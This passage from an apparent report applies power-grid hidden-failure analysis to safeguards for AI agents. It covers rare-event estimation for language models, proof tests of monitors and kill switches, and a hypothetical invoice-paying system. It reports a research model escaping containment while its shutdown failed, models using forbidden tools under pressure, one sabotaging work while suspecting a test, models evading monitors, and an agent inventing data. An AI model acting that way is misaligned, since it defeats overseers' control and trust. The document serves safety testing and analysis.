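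The argument assumes that an extra trip never prevents a blackout. The proof adds line j's trip at the end of the path, but a fault may expose the line much earlier. An early trip redirects power and could keep another line from tripping, which is why operators sometimes disconnect a line on purpose.

It also assumes that nothing else changes when x falls. Replacing a stuck timer fits that assumption well. Shortening a relay's reach may not, because the relay could then miss distant faults, and the model doesn't account for missed faults. The argument is therefore stronger for repairing defects than for changing settings.

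### Random chemistry and subset simulation

Another approach is to search directly for the combinations of outages that cause large blackouts. Rezaei, Eppstein and Hines do this with random chemistry sampling in *Rapid Assessment, Visualization and Mitigation of Cascading Failure Risk in Power Systems*. They applied it to a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers, and counted the loss of at least 5% of demand as a large blackout.

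1. Trip 80 components at random. This usually causes a large blackout.
2. Trip a random 40 of those 80. If there is still a large blackout, keep the 40. If not, try another 40, and start again after 20 failed attempts.
3. Reduce the set in the same way to 20, 14, 10, 7 and finally 5.
4. Test the pairs within the last five, then larger groups if necessary, until one causes a large blackout by itself.

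Only 540 of the 4.2 million possible pairs cause a large blackout, so testing pairs at random would take about 7,800 attempts on average to find one. Random chemistry found all 540. Rezaei and colleagues confirmed this by checking every pair. Random chemistry also found an estimated 57% of the dangerous triples that contain no dangerous pair.

To estimate the risk, they multiply each set's probability by the size of its blackout, add up the results and scale the total to allow for sets they have not found. They can tell roughly how many are missing from how often the search repeats itself, since a search that keeps finding the same sets has probably found most of them. The estimate settled after about 100,000 simulations, or 11 hours of computing. The estimate from ordinary simulation had not fully settled after 20 million, which would take 92 days.

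These figures are based on the assumption that outages are independent, but hidden failures make them dependent. If relay misoperations cause most double losses, as Gao and colleagues estimate, the method as tested finds the dangerous pairs but probably understates how often they occur. Rezaei and colleagues leave dependent outages for future work.

Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Li, Xu and colleagues used it in *Towards Efficient Probabilistic Simulations of Cascading Outages in Power Systems* (2026) to study how uncertain demand, wind and sunshine affect the size of a cascade. Their program simulates 2,000 sets of conditions and keeps the 20% that cause the most line outages. It makes small random changes to these, rejects any change that takes the cascade below the cutoff for that 20%, and again keeps the worst 20%. Each round reaches an event five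 times rarer than the last.

On the 118-bus network, estimating the probability of more than 14 outages, 0.0058, took 103 seconds, compared with 956 seconds for 100,000 runs of ordinary simulation. By the 100/p rule, though, about 17,000 ordinary runs would have been enough, so the real time saving was probably small. The saving would be much larger for rarer events. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁸ would take about 12 rounds, or 24,000 runs, compared with 10¹⁰ ordinary runs.

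This version includes no hidden failures, because the conditions fully determine how the cascade unfolds. The estimated probability also depends heavily on the assumed conditions. Increasing the capacity of each wind and solar plant from 50 to 100 MW raised the probability to 0.053, but increasing it to 200 MW lowered the probability to 0.014.

### Rare outputs of language models

Language models handle so many requests that even very rare failures matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behavior that occurs once in a million messages would appear 2,500 times a day, yet a test with 10,000 messages would probably miss it.

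A model's output can vary by chance because the input is random or because the model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a set of probabilities. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied random inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, to very small models with one to four layers. For each of 256 chosen tokens, they estimated how often the model would rank that token as the most likely to come next.

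The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which Wu and Hilton established with about 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling changes the input distribution to favor strings that make the target token more likely, then reweights the results.
- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal activations or output scores, and extrapolates to the rare cases. The better version splits each internal activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different runs, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

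Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behavior, and when it found none, it returned an estimate of zero. Extrapolation can work without finding one, but it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a method similar to subset simulation on the same models. Their method was often more accurate than extrapolation when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. Extrapolation did better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. For a catastrophic failure, a method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice even if its typical error is larger.

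They also point out that the reference values are uncertain. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%.

These experiments differ greatly from an agent's work. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the event was a single output token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviors people worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world.

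### Forecasting from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts how bad the worst case will be when a model receives far more queries than its developer tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that produced only safe responses in a brief test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing an unsafe one.

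Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests a way to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For the riskiest queries, the score that only one query in n exceeds should follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. On this line, the exponent of the riskiest query's probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing the behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. At 100,000 queries, a behavior that looked negligible in the test would appear in one out of ten responses to the riskiest query.

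They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

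Jones and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, using system prompts in place of queries. The average error was five percentage points. They note that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

The largest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six. The method also assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so the invoice company's forecast from a year of American bills would not cover bills from its first German supplier.

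### Methods for longer outputs

Several 2026 papers estimate the probability of a whole output instead of a single token. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) explicitly have agents in mind. They train a copy of the model to fail more often, sample outputs from the copy, and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

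The copy is hard to train because a yes-or-no event such as "the agent deleted important data" does not show which outputs came close. Yang and colleagues therefore use a separate signal to guide the training. In this example, it could be the probability of issuing a delete command, even though many delete commands are harmless. The signal affects only how efficient the search is, as long as it does not steer the copy away from some of the ways to fail.

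For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. The events were artificial, mostly the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in the output. Using artificial events made it possible to calculate the true probabilities, but the test did not cover real agent tasks, the outputs were at most 50 tokens long, and the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

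Other methods have different limits:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common. According to Yang and colleagues, this reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.
- *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes repeated random changes to complete outputs and favors those that score closer to the rare event. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it found no cases of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.
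- Liu and colleagues copy partly written outputs that look likely to lead to the event and drop some of the others. Suppose 4 out of 100 partial outputs look promising. The program continues 50 promising ones, which share a total weight of 0.04, and 50 ordinary ones, which share 0.96. The estimate has no systematic error even if the judgment of what looks promising is poor, though it may then be no more precise than ordinary sampling.

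### What blocks a direct transfer

None of these methods yet gives a usable probability for a cascade in an agent deployment. One obstacle is the lack of an agreed distribution of inputs. Grid engineers have decades of fault records for many lines, but a new agent deployment has no comparable record of tasks, documents and attacks.

*SCARCE* (2026), which applies subset simulation to attempts to make a chatbot break its rules, makes the share of hostile users an explicit assumption. In a made-up case, ordinary users trigger a violation once in 10⁷ messages and hostile users once in 1,000. The overall rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ if one user in 10,000 is hostile, but about 10⁻⁵, fifty times as high, if one in 100 is. Better sampling cannot reduce the uncertainty about the share of hostile users, who may also change their approach after each failure.

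The probability p of an unknown defect is also missing. Importance sampling can use p to estimate the probability of a chain of failures, but it can't supply p. Any error in p grows along the chain, so if p is 0.02 instead of 0.01, four independent failures together are 16 times as likely. Common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason, can matter even more. If one configuration error disables all four safeguards once in 10,000 exposures, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁴, even if a calculation that assumes independence gives a much lower figure.

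Sampling a language model has one advantage over simulating a grid. A simulated relay has only the defects an engineer programmed into it, but sampling runs the real model, with whatever defects its weights contain, including unknown ones. Someone still has to define the failure in advance, and the method won't find a backup that nobody can restore or a monitor that fails open unless those are part of the test.

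The third obstacle is the length of an agent's work. The weight of an output is a product with one factor for every token, so small differences between the copy and the original build up. Suppose each factor is independently either 0.9 or 1.1, with equal probability. The number of runs needed for a given precision then grows by about 1% per token:

| Length of output | Increase in runs needed |
|---|---|
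| 50 tokens | 1.6 times |
| 500 tokens | 145 times |
| 1,000 tokens | 21,000 times |
| 2,000 tokens | 440 million times |

The observed weights may not reveal that an estimate is too low. Suppose an agent has two equally likely ways to delete a database, and the copy has learned only one of them. Nearly every failure in the sample will be of that kind, the weights will look stable, and the estimate will be about half the true value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that observed weights can't show whether a method has missed a way to fail.

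*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a partial remedy, which is to use the altered model for only the first part of an output and then switch to the original. Every factor after the switch is 1, so the weight stops changing. This works if the opening largely determines whether the output will be harmful, which may not be true of an agent that goes wrong at step 300. Altering the model also requires access to its internals, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. Another partial remedy, Liu and colleagues' approach, needs no such ratios, but it does need a measure of how close a run is to failure. On a grid, that could be the number of lines that have tripped, but agents have no equally obvious measure.

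A deployer could still borrow the grid methods' use of stages. If a harmful outcome requires four failures in a row, testers could start some trials with the first failure already in place, others with the first two, and so on. If each stage has a probability of about 0.01, the 100/p rule gives 10,000 trials per stage, or 40,000 in all instead of 10¹⁰. This approach is an inference from the grid methods, and nobody has yet validated it on agents. It also requires starting each trial from a realistic state. An agent that has just caused the first failure may have notes, partial results and a growing error log that affect what it does next, and leaving these out would produce the wrong probability estimate.

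## Finding dormant failures by testing

The most direct way to find a dormant defect is to make the safeguard act, which engineers call a proof test. To test a protective relay, a technician feeds it the voltages and currents that a fault would produce and checks that it sends a trip signal.

### How long a defect goes unnoticed

Suppose a relay develops hidden defects at an average rate of r per year, and only a proof test, run every τ (tau) years, reveals them.

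1. The chance that a defect appears between two tests is about rτ, as long as that number is small.
2. The defect is equally likely to appear at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for half of it, τ/2, before the next test.
3. The expected time out of action per interval is therefore rτ × τ/2. Dividing by the length of the interval, τ, gives the share of time for which the relay is out of action:

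average unavailability ≈ rτ/2

For a relay that develops a defect once in 50 years on average, r is 0.02.

| Time between tests | Average unavailability |
|---|---|
| Six years | 6% |
| One year | 1% |
| One month | 0.08% |

(The approximation is slightly high for long intervals. The exact figure for six years is 5.8%.) If faults on the grid occur at random times, this is also the chance that the relay is defective when a fault occurs, so it is an estimate of p, the hidden-failure probability, for this kind of defect.

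The formula assumes the test finds every defect. Suppose a yearly test finds 80% of them and the other 20% stay in place for the relay's 20-year life. The defects the test can find contribute 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%, and the others contribute 0.2 × 0.02 × 20/2 = 4%. Testing monthly would lower the total only from 4.8% to about 4.1%, so a more thorough test would help this owner far more than a more frequent one.

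### Intervals on the grid and in aviation

North American owners of transmission equipment must follow a maintenance standard called PRC-005-6. Vertiv's *NERC PRC-005 Compliance Solutions*, a brochure for a testing service, gives maximum intervals of six years for unmonitored relays and 12 years for monitored digital ones. Both need calibration and a functional test. NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-005-6* also lets owners base intervals on their equipment's performance, except for station batteries, which need a fixed schedule.

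By the formula, doubling the test interval for monitored relays does no harm if monitoring catches at least half of the defects as they arise. At most half as many then remain for the test to find, and each lasts twice as long on average. But self-checks miss wrong settings, and a calibration test may miss them too, because it only checks the relay against its specified settings, which may themselves be wrong.

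The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the probability of a hidden failure instead of the time between tests. Its 2024 rule on system safety assessments, for large aircraft, requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to minimize them. A stricter test applies where two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer then has to show that:

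- adding more redundancy is impractical,
- a catastrophe would remain a remote possibility even with the hidden failure present, and
- the hidden failures that could combine with a given visible one have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

A relay with r = 0.02 would need a test about every five weeks to achieve an unavailability of 1 in 1,000. The comparison is loose, since one defective relay rarely causes a catastrophe, but it shows how much a six-year test interval depends on the rest of the grid to absorb a wrong trip.

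### When testing does harm

Relay owners can't simply test every month, because testing has costs of its own. If each test takes the relay out of service for a day, the lost time adds up:

| Time between tests | Undetected defects | Out of service for tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 6.00% | 0.05% | 6.05% |
| One year | 1.00% | 0.27% | 1.27% |
| Six months | 0.50% | 0.55% | 1.05% |
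| One month | 0.08% | 3.29% | 3.37% |

Monthly tests would leave this relay unavailable more of the time than yearly tests would. But a planned outage is less dangerous than a hidden failure, because operators know about the outage and can prepare for it.

Technicians also make mistakes. If one test in 100 leaves a defect that lasts until the next test, these defects add one percentage point to every row, and no testing schedule can bring the total below 1%. The maintenance evidence that Barnes and colleagues cite suggests that such mistakes are common, while recent misoperation records suggest a smaller but not negligible problem.

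Software is much easier to test than grid protection equipment, because a team can often test a copy while the original keeps working. But testing can still leave mistakes behind. A tester might exempt a test supplier from the spending monitor and forget to remove the exemption, which is the same error as a technician leaving a test switch open.

Software also doesn't wear out. Most of its defects arrive with a change, so a steady rate r describes them poorly. Suppose a company changes its agents or their tools 50 times a year, and each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling the monitor. That gives an r of 0.05, and a yearly test would leave the monitor unavailable 2.5% of the time. If the company instead tests each change before it goes live, the defects that the test can find will cause no downtime.

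Pan and colleagues likewise recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow changes, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. In the office-task experiments with delegated limits, a switch to cheaper workers exposed the defect, and a fixed testing schedule could not have accounted for the date of such a switch.

### Proof tests for the invoice system

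The company whose agents pay invoices could run the following tests on a copy of its system, using test accounts in place of real suppliers. These tests are adapted from relay practice and are not an established procedure.

| Test | What the company should see |
|---|---|
| Feed the monitor known violations, such as a $125,000 bill from a supplier that normally charges $1,250 | The monitor blocks them and lets ordinary bills through |
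| Restore the backup on an empty machine | The restored payments match the originals, and the restoration is fast enough to be useful |
| Order a halt while the agents are working | Payments stop, and the log shows how long that took |
| Withdraw the payment tool | The agent reports the problem and doesn't use the emergency transfer |
| Delay or corrupt the replies from each tool | The system holds the payment or asks a person |
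| Combine two of these faults | No unchecked payment goes out |

A fixed spending limit needs only a few trials, since it treats the same payment the same way every time. A monitor that uses a language model needs many more, because its answers can vary. If it catches all of 300 varied violations, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations like those. The test should also include ordinary bills, because a monitor that blocked every payment would get a perfect score on violations alone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm users as well as miss critical failures.

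The halt test has to cover the whole path from the alarm to the last action. OpenAI notes in its developer documentation on misalignment monitoring that setting up an alert for a suspicious request does not turn on automatic stopping. Some kinds of request trigger an alert but continue, and the monitoring does not cover one older interface. A developer who saw the alert arrive during a test could easily assume that the agent had stopped too.

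Withdrawing a tool tests the agent more than the software around it. In the pressure experiments, many models used a forbidden tool when the permitted one kept failing, so to pass, an agent must avoid forbidden tools as well as give a sensible error message.

### Which test finds the two-second timeout

The invoice system's spending monitor takes 0.4 seconds per payment, and the software lets a payment through if the monitor has not responded within two seconds. Some plausible tests would miss this defect.

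| Test | Result | Finds the defect? |
|---|---|---|
| One false invoice on a quiet day | Monitor blocks it after 0.4 seconds | No |
| Ten invoices at four a second, the last one false | Monitor blocks it after 1.75 seconds | No |
| 600 invoices at four a second, the fifth one false | Monitor blocks it after one second | Only if someone counts the timeouts |
| 600 invoices at four a second, the 300th one false | Payment goes out 43 seconds before the monitor's answer | Yes |
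| One false invoice, monitor slowed by one second | Monitor blocks it after 1.4 seconds | No |
| One false invoice, monitor slowed by three seconds | Payment goes out | Yes |
| Ordinary invoices, monitor switched off | All payments go out correctly | Only if someone expected them to stop |
| One false invoice, monitor switched off | Payment goes out | Yes |

The smallest successful tests need only one invoice. A large load test can miss the defect if the false invoice comes too early in the queue, even though 589 payments in that test go unchecked. A team that didn't know about the timeout could try delays of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and look for where the result changes.

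A test of ordinary invoices could look like a success with the monitor switched off. An engineer who wants the system to keep running would record that payments continued. The company has to decide before the test whether payments should stop when the monitor is off.

Every test that produces a bad payment combines two faults. A slow monitor does no damage if every invoice is right, and a working monitor catches a wrong invoice. The system would therefore pass if a team tested each fault separately, which is something like applying the N-1 criterion. Testing pairs takes more work, since ten possible faults make 45 pairs, but a team can start with pairs that combine a likely mistake with a failure of the safeguard meant to catch it. Jenkins and colleagues argue that analysis before deployment should also cover cascades, in which one agent's failure sets off failures in agents that depend on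 it.

### What fault-injection studies measure

Software engineers use the term "fault injection" for deliberately introducing errors. Chaos engineering applies it to a whole running service, for example by shutting down a server to see whether customers notice. Pan and colleagues group error injection with accelerated testing, in which engineers raise the stress on a product so that failures appear sooner.

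*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tested language-model agents this way. It ran 1,280 trials on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The injected faults included timeouts, limits on the number of requests, incomplete replies and changes in data format. Request limits did the most damage. In a separate test, rewording tasks without changing their meaning lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Both models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the test design would work with any model.

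The experiments on silent API failures, described earlier, injected plausible wrong numbers. These are harder to handle than timeouts because an agent can retry after a timeout, but it has to suspect that a number is wrong before it can respond.

Success rates like these are a poor measure of safeguards. If a monitor fails open, the agent may finish more tasks because nothing interrupts it. A company that wants to find hidden failures therefore needs to record each safeguard's dependability and security, in the relay sense, separately. Few published experiments inject a fault into the safeguard itself, which is how a tester would find the two-second timeout.

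### A shutdown that failed

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an outside service from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not happen. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

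If the shutdown was already defective before that run, this was a hidden failure in the strict sense. A test of detection alone would have passed, because the alarm worked. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI had also set a monitoring rule that a run stops if staff cannot clear a flag within 30 minutes. That rule may not have covered this run, but any such rule depends on a working shutdown mechanism, and only a trial shows whether the mechanism works.

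In November, OpenAI announced a central halt system, which it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site Phoenix explains the steps in 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026):

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop.
2. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
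3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permission checks, and OpenAI is working to remove it. If the invoice company's agents were sending four payments a second, 140 would go through during a 35-second delay and 36,000 during a delay of two and a half hours.

Control Room also fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, so if it died, all that work would stop and everyone would notice. This removes one kind of hidden failure, but the system still needs proof tests. For example, a faulty permission check that approves every request would look healthy until someone ordered a halt.

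OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's wider safeguards. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continually test the containment by trying to get past it. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system automatically pages the security staff and stops the job.

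Continual testing reduces τ almost to zero. It also suits a threat that searches for weaknesses, because a technician with a fixed checklist does not imitate such a threat well. The remaining risk is that the models running the tests will miss weaknesses that a more capable model could find. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced plans for such testing in August, a month before the September escape. Either the testing was not yet fully in place when the escape happened, or it missed something.

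### Models that recognize a test

The main objection to using proof tests on agents is that a language model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. A relay responds to a given current in the same way whether it comes from a fault or from a technician's equipment.

Evidence is growing that models notice when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports on the model's safety tests, describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Recognizing a test does not prove that a model changes its behavior. In the AI lab experiment described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro often mentioned that it might be in a test and sabotaged the work anyway.

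If behavior does change, more trials will not correct the error. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of real cases, but recognizes 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.4%. In 300 trials, they have a 30% chance of seeing no violations, in which case they would conclude that the true rate is probably below 1%. With 30,000 trials, they would have a precise estimate, but it would still be one-fifth of the true rate.

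In the invoice system, the objection applies to tests whose outcome depends on a model's choice, such as whether the agent uses the emergency transfer when the payment tool fails. It also applies to tests of a monitor that uses a language model, which may catch a crude planted violation more easily than a real one. Timeouts, spending limits, backups and permission checks are ordinary software and, like relays, can't recognize a test, so the case for proof tests applies to them almost unchanged.

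A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may also behave well in real use if it can't reliably tell the two apart. This protection weakens as models get better at recognizing tests, and it fails in any real situation that no tester would plausibly stage.

Testers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, but this check is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning. The institute and the GPT-6.2 Astra system card also describe tests in which newer models were better at evading some monitors.

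The evaluation group METR (2026) weighed such evidence in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

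METR's reasoning resembles judging a grid safe because its load is light, without being sure that the relays work. Such a judgment can be correct, but the reason for it no longer holds once the load grows, and models' capabilities, the equivalent of load here, are growing quickly.

### Tests that resemble real work

A model is less likely to recognize a test that resembles ordinary work. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI replays records of real coding sessions with a new model and observes its behavior before letting staff use it outside containment. A company could do the same with last quarter's invoices, adding one fault to an otherwise genuine sequence. The records stop matching, however, as soon as the new model does something the old one did not.

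Tests can also be built from failures in use. OpenAI describes building evaluations from failures it had observed in models working on long tasks. Models that improved on these evaluations also behaved more safely in production. This is some of the more encouraging evidence on the main objection, because if the models had simply learned to recognize the tests, their scores would not have predicted their behavior in use. The improvement may not extend to kinds of failure that nobody has observed.

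Real disturbances can also serve as tests. Barnes and colleagues describe a supervisory system, proposed by Gao and colleagues, that records a relay's internal state during each fault and compares it with measurements from other devices. This can reveal a wrong setting even if the relay did not trip. Similarly, the invoice company could check the monitor's log for timeouts after every busy day, including days without a loss.

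## Limiting the damage of failures that were not found

Testing will miss some defects, so grid engineers also try to limit the harm those defects can do. They can make relays check one another, or keep the grid far enough from its limits that a wrong trip does little damage. Both methods have counterparts for AI agents, though few of those have been tested.

### Relays that have to agree

A supervising relay is connected in series with the main relay, so the breaker opens only if both signal a trip. Barnes and colleagues describe this as a logical "and". Suppose the zone 3 timer on line A sticks closed and a tree falls on line B. The supervising relay's own timer is still running when line B's breaker clears the fault, so line A stays in service. However, a failure in either relay can now prevent a necessary trip.

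Utilities usually connect redundant relays in parallel, so that either one can trip the line. This arrangement is one source of the bias toward dependability that Thorp and Wang link to hidden failures. Two-out-of-three voting is a compromise in which the line trips only if at least two of three relays operate.

Suppose each relay trips wrongly in 1% of exposures and misses 0.2% of the faults it should clear. That five-to-one ratio matches utility records cited by Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2011), in *Line Protection*. If the relays fail independently, the arrangements compare as follows:

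| Arrangement | Wrong trips | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 0.2% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 1.99% | 0.0004% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Three relays, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.0012% |

Voting improves both columns, and on these numbers it makes wrong trips 34 times rarer. In a more realistic calculation, voting reduced misoperations only about threefold, according to Barnes and colleagues. That calculation comes from *Using Fault Tree Analysis to Evaluate Protection Scheme Redundancy* (Sandoval, Ventura Santana and colleagues, 2010), which studied the protection of a transformer. A fault tree works back from an unwanted event to the component failures that could cause it. It adds their probabilities where any one failure is enough and multiplies them where several have to coincide.

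Shared parts probably explain much of the difference. In the voting scheme, the third relay uses the same current sensors and power supply as one of the other two. If a shared sensor gives a false reading, two relays vote wrongly and outvote the correct one. A third set of sensors and power supplies would avoid this, but Sandoval and colleagues consider it very expensive. They found that a cheaper measure, thorough testing at installation, cut the share of time a single-relay scheme was unable to clear a fault from 0.18% to 0.08%. These results are calculated from estimated failure rates, not counted in the field.

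Refusing an agent's action or halting the agent is the equivalent of a trip. If the invoice company requires all three checks to approve every payment, any one of them can refuse it, as with relays in parallel. If two of three monitors must agree to halt an agent, the company gets fewer false alarms but may miss a danger that only one monitor can detect.

### Changing the rule under stress

Adaptive protection adjusts this balance as conditions change. For example, any one of three relays might be able to trip a line on a quiet day, but two would have to agree when the grid is stressed, because a needless trip would then do more harm. *Implementation of the Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme* (2011), a Virginia Tech thesis, presents a working version.

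Barnes and colleagues point out that adaptive settings cannot correct for a faulty sensor. The adaptive part could also have a hidden failure. If the signal that reports stress is stuck on "normal", the scheme will appear to work until it needs to change its settings.

The rule does not transfer simply to agents because a wrong stop has different consequences. A wrongly tripped line forces its power onto lines that may already be full. A wrongly held invoice usually just waits. Suppose a harmful payment would cost the company $100,000 and holding a good one costs $50 in staff time. If P is the chance that the payment is harmful, holding it is worthwhile when:

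P × 100,000 > (1 − P) × 50

This is true whenever P is above 0.05%, so one alarm from a reasonably good monitor is enough to justify stopping an agent. Pressure can also make agents more likely to break rules, which raises P. Stress is therefore a reason for this company to require less agreement before stopping an agent, which is the opposite of the rule for relays.

The answer changes if other systems depend on the agent. If stopping it would cost $20,000, P has to exceed 17% to justify stopping, and waiting for a second monitor may make sense. During the AWS outage, automatic health checks removed working equipment that other systems depended on. A company would need to know what depends on each agent before choosing a stopping rule for it.

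### When several checks miss the same thing

Suppose three checks each miss 5% of harmful payments. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss a payment with probability:

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a common cause, such as an error in the supplier database that all three use. That cause defeats every check at once in 0.5% of cases. The remaining misses, 4.5% for each check, are still independent:

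0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051, or 0.51%

Because of the common cause, about 51 out of 10,000 harmful payments now get through instead of one, even though each check would get the same score as before if tested separately.

Adding a fourth check with the same weakness barely helps, because the rate can't fall below 0.5%. Halving the share of misses that have a common cause reduces the rate to about 0.26%. The company would therefore gain more by giving one check a different source of information than by adding another check.

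Schweitzer and colleagues describe a physical example from the 2003 blackout. A remote terminal, which sends a substation's measurements to the control room, had two power supplies so that it could keep working if one failed. Both failed because the ground voltage at the site rose.

### Identical or different relays

Engineers disagree about whether redundant relays should come from the same manufacturer. The Texas grid operator's guide generally advises against using two identical protection systems, since one design flaw could disable both. But in a survey cited by Sandoval and colleagues, 55% of US and Canadian utilities used one manufacturer for both main protection systems.

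The main argument for identical relays is that they reduce human error. Staff have only one product to learn and one set of settings to work out, and they can compare the two relays' records directly. Different brands may also contain the same parts. Schweitzer and colleagues cite capacitors in early digital relays whose values drifted with age, which led to design changes across the industry. They argue that most common-cause failures come from errors in settings or system design, and that careful review prevents these better than a second brand does.

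The three sources are less independent than they look. Schweitzer and colleagues work for a company that makes relays, as do most of Sandoval's co-authors, and Barnes and colleagues rely on Sandoval's paper when they recommend identical relays. On settings, Sandoval and colleagues list as an advantage that engineers can "design one system and use it twice", but this also copies any mistake in the design. The Texas guide's concern is reasonable where staff can manage two products well.

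The case for identical systems is weaker for language models than for relays. Two relays of the same type wear out separately, so the second protects against a broken part in the first. A second copy of a model has the same weights and blind spots. It may catch an error that arose by chance, but it is a poor check on a systematic one.

A different model is better, but the studies of correlated errors found that different models also tend to share wrong answers. Conventional software has a similar problem. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites an experiment in which independently written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

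Using different models also helps little if they all rely on the same false information. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked a Claude model to look the list up, Claude created an empty file named after the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

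### A gate with its own evidence

Xia tested what happens when an agent and its safeguard have the same false information. The test used a simulated local grid with 26 solar systems whose output the operator had limited. Each request was to let some of them export more power. A request was unsafe if granting it would raise the voltage anywhere on the grid above 105% of normal.

A gate had to approve each request. It predicted the resulting voltages with a computer model of the grid, but the model relied on the same measurements and records as whoever made the request. Without an attack, the gate approved 3% of the unsafe requests. When an attacker falsified the solar systems' data in a way that passed the usual error checks, the gate approved 95%.

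Xia then added two checks:

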